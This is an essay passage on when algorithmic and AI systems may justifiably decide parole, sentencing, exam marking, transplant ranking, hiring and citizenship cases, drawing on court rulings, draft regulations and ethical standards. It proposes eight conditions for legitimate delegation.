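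He lost. The court said that judges may consider such scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision outside prison. They must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. The court required reports containing the scores to warn that the method was secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it rates minority offenders as riskier than it should.

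The limit on severity protects the principle that punishment should match what the offender deserves, because it bars judges from using a forecast to lengthen a sentence. But a judge who was swayed by the score can comply on paper by citing the offence and the criminal record, which almost every file contains. In Loomis's own case, the trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, which nobody can check. The warnings advise caution but don't specify how much judges should discount the score.

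The court also left open how much influence a score may have before it becomes decisive. It thought Loomis could adequately challenge the score because he could check the facts about himself, although he never learned how the tool weighed them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS well. A year later, in *State v. Walls*, a Kansas appeals court required more openness, holding that a defendant should have seen his full assessment from a different tool. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case, so there is no national rule.

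A prisoner seeking parole has even less protection. In *Greenholtz v. Nebraska Penal Inmates* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives prisoners no right to early release. Where state law creates an expectation of release, the parole board need only give the prisoner a chance to be heard and, if it refuses parole, a statement of why. The Court did not consider whether a machine could conduct the hearing or write the statement.

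Later American rules mostly cover other institutions. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, keep it under human oversight and offer people a way to appeal, but it let each agency's chief AI officer waive these requirements. California privacy rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care are due to bind companies from January 2027. Under their unusually exact definition of human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules don't apply to a company whose staff do all this, so companies have a strong incentive to claim it in job descriptions even when it isn't true.

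### Courts in India and South Korea

India's proposed court rules are stricter about using AI to predict behaviour than about using it to advise on sentencing. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published for comment in June, would forbid courts to use AI to score anyone's risk of absconding or reoffending, or to judge whether a witness is credible. They would also forbid any AI prediction of how an accused person will behave, and no authority could relax these bans. But an AI system could advise on a sentence if a judge evaluated the question independently. The rules were still a draft in late November, according to a report on AI in Indian courts by the Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026).

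This reverses the common assumption that forecasts are safer to automate than judgements about what people deserve. The reversal makes sense if the main worry is that courts will treat people as objects to predict, but the two kinds of system are hard to separate. If Indian judges have given longer sentences to people they expected to reoffend, a system fitted to those sentences will also reflect those expectations. It could then recommend an extra year for someone who resembles the people judges thought dangerous, without ever producing a risk score.

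Under the draft, officials would answer for any decision they made with AI, and couldn't excuse a clearly wrong one by pointing to an opaque system or an invented precedent. The rule on checking is weaker, because the responsible official could skip verifying an AI output by recording reasons in writing. An official at a body like the Tasmanian parole board might therefore have used a false citation after noting that there was no time to look it up. The official would be accountable afterwards, but the person affected would still have to discover the error.

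South Korea is moving towards some of the uses that India would forbid. In December 2025 its Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap, whose tasks include improving sentencing and the assessment of recidivism. Choi and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, argue that, from the start, designers should build in the principle of culpability, judicial independence and the duty to give reasons. The culpability principle requires punishment to correspond to blame, so it protects the idea that punishment should be deserved.

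Choi and Oh propose separating the finding of guilt, the choice of legal provision and the sentence in training data. This is a good idea because a single prediction of the final outcome hides which of these a system got wrong. They also want simple, interpretable models and methods that show how much each fact contributed to an output. Such a method might show that unemployment added four months to a recommended sentence. It wouldn't show that unemployment makes anyone more blameworthy, so a court could publish the figure and still violate the principle. Korean research may not be ready for this work. When Choi and Oh reviewed it, they found no study co-written by an engineer and a jurist, and no legal study that evaluated a Korean model.

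### Grading duties by impact

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, sets stricter requirements for decisions that could do more harm. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels, from minor and brief effects to severe and irreversible ones. The system may decide without a person at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. There, anyone refused a benefit or service must also receive a meaningful explanation with the refusal. People must have a way to challenge decisions at every level.

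Grading keeps strong safeguards from becoming routine in trivial cases. But the department grades its own systems, and can make one look less serious by describing its effects as temporary. Publishing the assessments helps outsiders notice this. The levels also depend on the size of the harm, not the kind of judgement, so the department could have the same duties for a system that rates a person's honesty as for one that measures a boat.

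| Rule | What it mainly protects | May a machine decide alone? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Human decision, contestability | Only by contract, consent or an authorising law | In force |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Explanation | The ruling doesn't address this | In force |
| AI Act bans | Desert, relevant grounds | No, and people may not use the banned systems either | In force |
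| AI Act high-risk duties | Human oversight, explanation | Not banned in general, but people must be able to intervene | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Loomis | Desert, independent reasons | No | Binding in Wisconsin |
| India's court rules | Human decision | No | Draft |
| South Korea's roadmap | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Adopted plan |
| Canada's directive | Contestability, explanation | At the lower two levels | In force for federal departments |

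### What the laws leave open

None of these rules settles how much a person must contribute before a decision is really made by a human. California's definition comes closest, but it does not require employers to show that their reviewers notice mistakes. Employers could easily test this by planting errors.

Most of the rules also regulate how decisions are made more than the reasons for them. A parole authority could have a person make every decision, explain each refusal accurately and hear every appeal, and still keep a man in prison because his family lives too far away to visit. The AI Act's bans and the Loomis limit on severity restrict what may count against people, but they don't set the level of risk that justifies refusing a prisoner early release.

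The laws treat a human decision-maker as a protection, which is reasonable when the human is competent and fair. But they give a prisoner who faces a prejudiced board no way to choose a better machine. India's draft contains a presumption in favour of adopting AI in courts, but it does not extend to decisions.

A parliament that authorises fully automated decisions under Article 22 must add safeguards for the people affected, but it can leave the choice of target and cut-off score to the vendor.

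## Standards that would justify delegation

A parliament can make delegation lawful without giving the people affected a good reason to accept it. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several standards for what would count as a good reason.

### What teachers could endorse

In *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that an action is permissible only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. They call this the Reasonable Endorsement Test. For automated decisions, they look at whether the system is reliable, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how high the stakes are, and whether some groups bear an unjustified share of the burden.

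Rubel and colleagues apply the test to IMPACT, a scoring system that Washington's public schools used to find and dismiss ineffective teachers. The schools fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% in 2010 and 5% in 2011. A large part of the score was a statistical estimate of how much each teacher had added to students' results in annual tests. According to the American Statistical Association, studies find that teachers account for only about 1–14% of the variation in such results. Poverty accounts for some of the rest, and in the city's poorest ward 88% of students came from low-income families. One teacher so impressed classroom observers that they asked to film her as an example to others, but her students' test results lowered her evaluation to average. The burden plausibly fell hardest on minority teachers, who tended to work in the poorest wards. Rubel and colleagues conclude that teachers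 could reasonably endorse being judged on how well they teach, but not by IMPACT.

The main objection is that the test seems to give everyone a veto. A prisoner is unlikely to endorse a tool that keeps him locked up, even a good one. Rubel and colleagues reply that reasonable people accept fair terms of cooperation if others do, and compare their own burdens with those that others would bear under the alternatives. A teacher who taught badly couldn't reject an accurate evaluation just because she lost her job over it. This reply works well for IMPACT, whose faults are glaring. It helps less with choosing a cut-off for parole, because reasonable people disagree about how to weigh wrongful detention against crime.

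The endorsement test differs from judging by results alone when a flawed tool does good overall, even if IMPACT fails both standards for the same faults. If firing 20 good teachers by mistake somehow raised test scores across the city, someone who cared only about the total might approve, but under the endorsement test the schools would still owe those teachers a justification they could accept.

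The factor of relative burden can favour a tool that makes more mistakes. Rubel and colleagues imagine a risk tool that wrongly labels 13% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants as high-risk, because police stop and search Black people more often. They compare it with a tool that wrongly labels 13% of both groups, in a place where the police don't discriminate. They find the first tool objectionable and the second possibly acceptable, although the second is worse for white defendants and no better for Black ones. Their objection makes sense as a complaint about passing on the effects of discriminatory policing, but it would be a poor reason to make the first tool less accurate for white defendants.

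### Four benchmarks for a police tool

Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, start from what citizens need. People should have rational grounds to trust a decision-making system and an effective way to act on their distrust. The paper proposes four benchmarks: accuracy, fairness, transparency with accountability, and respect for privacy and free expression. It applies them to HART, a learned system that police in Durham, England, used to help with custody decisions. HART forecast whether a suspect would commit a serious offence, a lesser one or none within two years. Scaled to 1,000 cases, its results on data it had not learned from were:

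| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate risk | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low risk | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |
| Total | 119 | 483 | 398 | 1,000 |

HART was right in 628 cases, or about 63%. Scantamburlo and colleagues calculate that random guessing in proportion to the actual size of each risk group would score 41%, and that calling everyone "moderate" would score 48%. Only 63 of the 185 people HART rated high-risk committed a serious offence. Its low-risk ratings were more reliable, since only seven of those 305 people did so. Its developers made a policy choice to treat missing a dangerous person as worse than raising a false alarm.

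Scantamburlo and colleagues could not reach a conclusion about HART's fairness because the validation study did not provide the necessary information about protected groups. Its forecasts also lacked transparency because they depended on nearly 4.5 million decision points, too many for anyone to trace. The benchmark for privacy and expression covers harms to people the police may never arrest. For example, police in New Orleans used software that analysed social media for links to gangs. People who know about such software may stop saying what they think online.

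These benchmarks have no pass marks, and they can conflict. For example, checking a tool for racial bias requires data about race, which is among the most sensitive information an institution can hold. Scantamburlo and colleagues acknowledge such conflicts and offer the benchmarks only as a basis for minimum requirements. That is a reasonable reply, and the benchmarks did reveal gaps in what was known about HART's fairness, even without pass marks. However, a tool could do well on all four benchmarks even if nobody with the authority to adopt it had done so.

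### Better than the officials it would replace

Moor's view that results should settle who decides implies a simpler standard, under which delegation is justified if the machine does better than the people who decide now. Defenders of this standard can point to weaknesses in human judgement. Dyevre reports that in the New York bail data Kleinberg and colleagues studied, judges released defendants with a forecast risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Even a model fitted to the judges' own decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, presumably because it reproduced their usual policy without their lapses. Judges also probably do not consider everything about a person. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model their bail decisions.

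The main objection comes from Estlund, who argues that doing better does not entitle anyone to rule. Defenders of delegation can reply that the present arrangement also needs justifying, because somebody is already ruling and a legislature that knowingly keeps a worse process causes avoidable suffering. This reply shows that results matter a great deal, but it still relies on a legislature to make the change.

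"Better" also depends on what one values. Dyevre describes a simulation of Virginia's sentencing tool in which following its recommendations consistently would have shortened sentences and slightly increased reoffending. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two effects, which accuracy figures cannot settle. An institution should also compare the machine with a corrected version of its human process. A reanalysis of the New York data estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred clearly helped, but the benefit of replacing every decision depended on assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve.

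### Eight conditions and the evidence for them

Each of these standards leaves out something that another includes. Together with the arguments about authority and appeals, they suggest eight conditions:

1. The target matches the purpose of the decision. Evidence would be a written statement of the purpose, and tests on cases where the target and the purpose diverge.
2. The system does measurably better than the present human process. Evidence would be a trial on the institution's own cases, with the measure of success fixed beforehand.
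3. The system handles unusual cases competently or passes them to a person. Evidence would be separate results for rare kinds of case, including cases the system failed to recognise as rare.
4. A body entitled to hand over the power has done so. Evidence would be a public decision that specifies the target, the forbidden facts and the cut-off.
5. The decision subject gets reasons that he or she can use. Evidence would be that correcting the stated fault changes the result, and that people who receive the reasons know what to dispute.
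6. The decision subject can contest the decision. Evidence would be how long appeals take, how many succeed, and how often reviewers catch planted errors.
7. A named person answers for the system and its decisions. Evidence would be that person's power to stop the system, and real consequences for ignoring its faults.
8. The institution can withdraw the system. Evidence would be a successful rehearsal without it, staff who can still do the work, and a way to reopen past decisions.

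Institutions often claim to meet the second condition on thin evidence. Michigan's prison service planned to begin testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) points out that their announcement doesn't explain how they calculated the figure. If the old method was right 60% of the time, the new one could be right 78% of the time, or 72% if the figure means 30% fewer errors.

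Agreement with officials is also not evidence that a machine decides better than they do. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares recommendations by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases. This can show where the models and officials differ, but not who was right. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2017) used a more suitable method, a close approximation to a randomised experiment, to study how forecasts affected Pennsylvania's parole decisions and later reoffending.

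Rubel and colleagues report that Houston's schools refused to correct errors in teachers' scores, partly because rerunning the analysis would be expensive and would change every other teacher's score. A system whose scores depend on one another needs a budget and a procedure for corrections before anyone loses a job.

### What accuracy can buy

Some of these conditions allow compromise. A patient might accept a less detailed explanation in return for a better chance of survival, and an exam board might limit appeals to keep marking affordable. Weak performance on unusual cases matters less if people reliably take over those cases. A small measured advantage may also be enough when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

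Greater accuracy can't make up for a mismatched target, because it only makes the system better at the wrong task. Defenders of authorisation treat it as an absolute requirement because of Estlund's objection, and those who think some decisions can't be delegated treat having an answerable person the same way. The ability to withdraw a system also seems close to absolute, since without it nobody could act if any other condition failed. This is compatible with Moor's example of cars that passengers can't override, because a government could still take all such cars off the road.

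Some proposals would require human judgement however well a machine performs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law and the correction law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would forbid the state's corrections department to use AI in deciding whom to release on parole. It contains no exception for a tool that proves more accurate or less biased. The ban would protect prisoners from bad tools and from officials who use them to avoid responsibility, but it would also prevent the department from using a good tool to help a prisoner whom the board had underestimated.

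### Marking an essay

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, doesn't allow AI to be the only marker of students' work in the qualifications it regulates. Its rules define an assessor as a person, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, so a more accurate system would still not qualify. But Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) gives other objections that better systems might overcome, including bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody can explain. Ofqual considers AI promising for checking human marking and training new markers. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's head told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the main marker.

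The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that AI can already make assessment more consistent, and that rules should develop with the evidence and not obstruct progress. The association is a trade body with an interest in the outcome, but its argument is reasonable. Ofqual's claim that current systems lack "true semantic understanding" is a weak basis for a lasting ban, because examiners can test whether a system rewards good arguments in plain words and rejects fluent nonsense, which is what matters to a student.

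Essay marking is well suited to delegation because nearly all the relevant evidence is on the page and another examiner can mark the same essay again. A learned system could mark practice essays on its own now, if teachers can correct it. In a national exam, it should start as a second marker, with a person settling any large disagreement. It could become the main marker if it passed tests on unusual essays in each subject, the regulator changed its rules to allow this, and every student could have their essay re-marked by a person who hadn't seen the machine's mark.

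### Ranking patients for a kidney

Computers already rank patients for kidney transplants under published rules in countries including the United States and Britain. Lives depend on these decisions, but a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. to make them would be badly placed to choose fairly. People do the difficult moral work when they write the rules, which they can do slowly and in public.

A learned system could improve the medical forecasts that the rules use, such as how long a particular kidney is likely to last in a particular patient. Doctors can check these forecasts against results, though they must account for having results only from patients who received a transplant. Surveys could inform the choice of how much expected benefit should count against urgency or years of waiting. But a system shouldn't learn those weights from people's answers and apply them directly, because patients couldn't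 tell whether it counted drinking against them for medical reasons or as punishment.

A machine should rank patients for donated kidneys, but an accountable public body should choose the priorities it follows. A donated kidney deteriorates too quickly for a long appeal, so patients need to be able to see and correct their records before one becomes available. A surgeon should be able to stop a transplant for a medical reason that the system missed, but should have to record that reason. With those safeguards, requiring a person to approve every ranking would probably lead to more favouritism than good judgement.

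### Shortlisting for a job

An employer usually has the right to choose its staff, so authorisation is the easy part. The target is harder. Past managers' choices carry their prejudices, and later performance ratings exist only for people who got the job. An employer could learn more by interviewing a random sample of the applicants its system rejected, mixed with those it shortlisted, without telling the interviewers which were which. If the interviewers wanted to hire just as many of the rejected applicants, the system would be adding little by their standards. (A trial period at work would be a better test still, but an expensive one.)

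An employer can justifiably let a system check stated requirements, such as a nursing licence, and score work samples that resemble the job. The employer shouldn't let it reject people for their predicted "fit" or for a personality inferred from video. Rejected applicants should learn which requirement they failed and be able to have a person check that finding. A wrongful rejection by one employer usually does modest harm, so these safeguards can be quick and cheap. They need to be much stronger when one vendor's system controls access to most jobs in a trade.

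### Judging good character for citizenship

Many countries require applicants for citizenship to show good character. No later event reveals whether an official judged this correctly. A system could predict whether a new citizen will commit a crime, but a law-abiding person may be cruel, and someone with an old conviction may have become admirable. It could instead imitate officials' past verdicts, but it would then copy any tendency to distrust applicants from particular countries. No available target matches the purpose of the requirement, so the first condition fails however accurate the system becomes.

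That rules out letting a machine refuse anyone on grounds of character, but not all automation. A legislature could list conditions that normally settle the matter in an applicant's favour, such as having no convictions and no unpaid taxes, and let a computer approve anyone who meets these conditions. Officials would decide every other case after hearing the applicant's side. They might still treat referral by the computer as a bad sign. The agency could reduce this risk by also sending them some applicants who had met the conditions, without telling them which ones.

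### Granting parole

Under a 2024 Louisiana law, a risk score alone can rule out parole. Prisoners whom a tool called TIGER rates as a moderate or high risk can't get a parole hearing, ProPublica reported in 2025. About 13,000 people have such ratings, though not all would otherwise be eligible. One of them is Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Officials told him he could do nothing to change his score. Most of the factors in it come from his past, such as his age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, and none reflects what he has done to reform himself in prison.

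Elected legislators passed the law, so it satisfies the condition of authorisation, though scholars have questioned whether it is constitutional. It does badly on most of the other conditions. Researchers developed TIGER to identify which prisoners needed counselling or training, but the state now uses it as a barrier to release. Rubel and colleagues make the same point about COMPAS, arguing that people could more plausibly endorse using it to choose treatment than to set sentences. Alexander's health also makes his case unusual, and the parole board has no power to take that into account.

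In 2021 the board had released Alonzo Allen, who had the same score as Alexander and a similar record. By the time of the report, he had spent nearly four years working and complying with his parole conditions. One success doesn't show that the score was wrong, because many people at moderate risk never reoffend. But Allen's case illustrates what a hearing can add, since a board member asked him whether he thought the tool might be mistaken about him, and his prison's warden described how he had changed.

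Human boards also make serious mistakes, but written reasons can help to expose them, as in Tasmania. In October 2026 the High Court in England upheld a prisoner's challenge to a Parole Board decision, according to Administrative Court Blog's *“Considerable Caution” in Approaching Unproven Allegations and Drill Music* (2026). The board had not been careful enough with unproven allegations and had drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The court accepted that several weak steps can together make a decision irrational.

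A learned system should therefore not be able to refuse parole or block a hearing. A parole board may use the system's forecast as evidence of risk if the system has proved accurate on that state's prisoners, takes account of their recent conduct, and leaves the board to judge what they deserve. The prisoner who has served twelve years for robbery should be able to see his 18% score, correct his file, and hear from a person why 18% is or isn't low enough.

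### A prisoner who chooses the machine

George Camarena, a prisoner at San Quentin in California, said in San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* that he didn't trust AI to decide on his freedom, but that prisoners should be able to opt in or out "because it's their life". Prisoners can find it hard to consent freely, but one who has access to a fair parole board might still prefer the machine.

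The choice of the person affected by a decision should count for a lot where a condition exists mainly for their benefit. They could give up a face-to-face hearing or accept a shorter explanation, as people sometimes settle a case without a trial. They can't waive conditions that also protect other people, such as accuracy, authorisation and having a person who is answerable for the decision.

His choice may also affect other prisoners. If those with the strongest records choose the machine, the board may start to treat a request for a hearing as a sign that someone has something to hide. Prisoners would then feel pressure to choose the machine, so the choice would no longer be voluntary. A parole authority could offer the choice as a trial, as long as board members don't know who declined the machine and anyone it denies parole can still have a hearing.

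### When the board is much worse

The strongest argument for relaxing the conditions is that some parole boards do their job badly. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) found that some American states refuse eight in ten applicants, who then wait between one and 15 years for another hearing. The reasons for refusal are often unclear or unrelated to whether the person is ready to leave. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) describes an analysis of New York data which suggests that the state could double its parole release rate without raising the arrest rate among those released. If that estimate is even roughly right, insisting on human judgement has kept many people in prison for no good reason.

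Releasing more prisoners can lead to more arrests even if the rearrest rate stays the same. Suppose a board releases 300 of 1,000 prisoners and police later rearrest 45 of them, or 15%. If the state released another 300 with the same level of risk, police would rearrest another 45, while the other 255 would go free without being rearrested. Some of those 45 would have offended anyway when their sentences ended. The additional releases may well be worth making, but they impose a risk on the public, so elected representatives should decide.

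The researchers didn't propose replacing the board. One of them, Hannah Laqueur, hoped that the forecasts would support reform by exposing how many low-risk people stay in prison past their minimum sentence. A legislature could go further and let the machine decide only in favour of release. Prisoners it rated low-risk would leave once they had served their minimum sentence, unless the board gave a specific reason that a court could review. Everyone else would still get a hearing.

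This would give much of the benefit without letting a machine keep anyone in prison. The legislature would have to accept a lower standard of proof that the machine is better, which is reasonable when delay means people lose years of freedom. A bad board does not justify dropping the requirement for authorisation or for an answerable person, because a legislature can provide both in the law that introduces the tool. If it refuses to act, the prisoners have a serious complaint against it, but the company that built the better machine still has no right to decide their cases.
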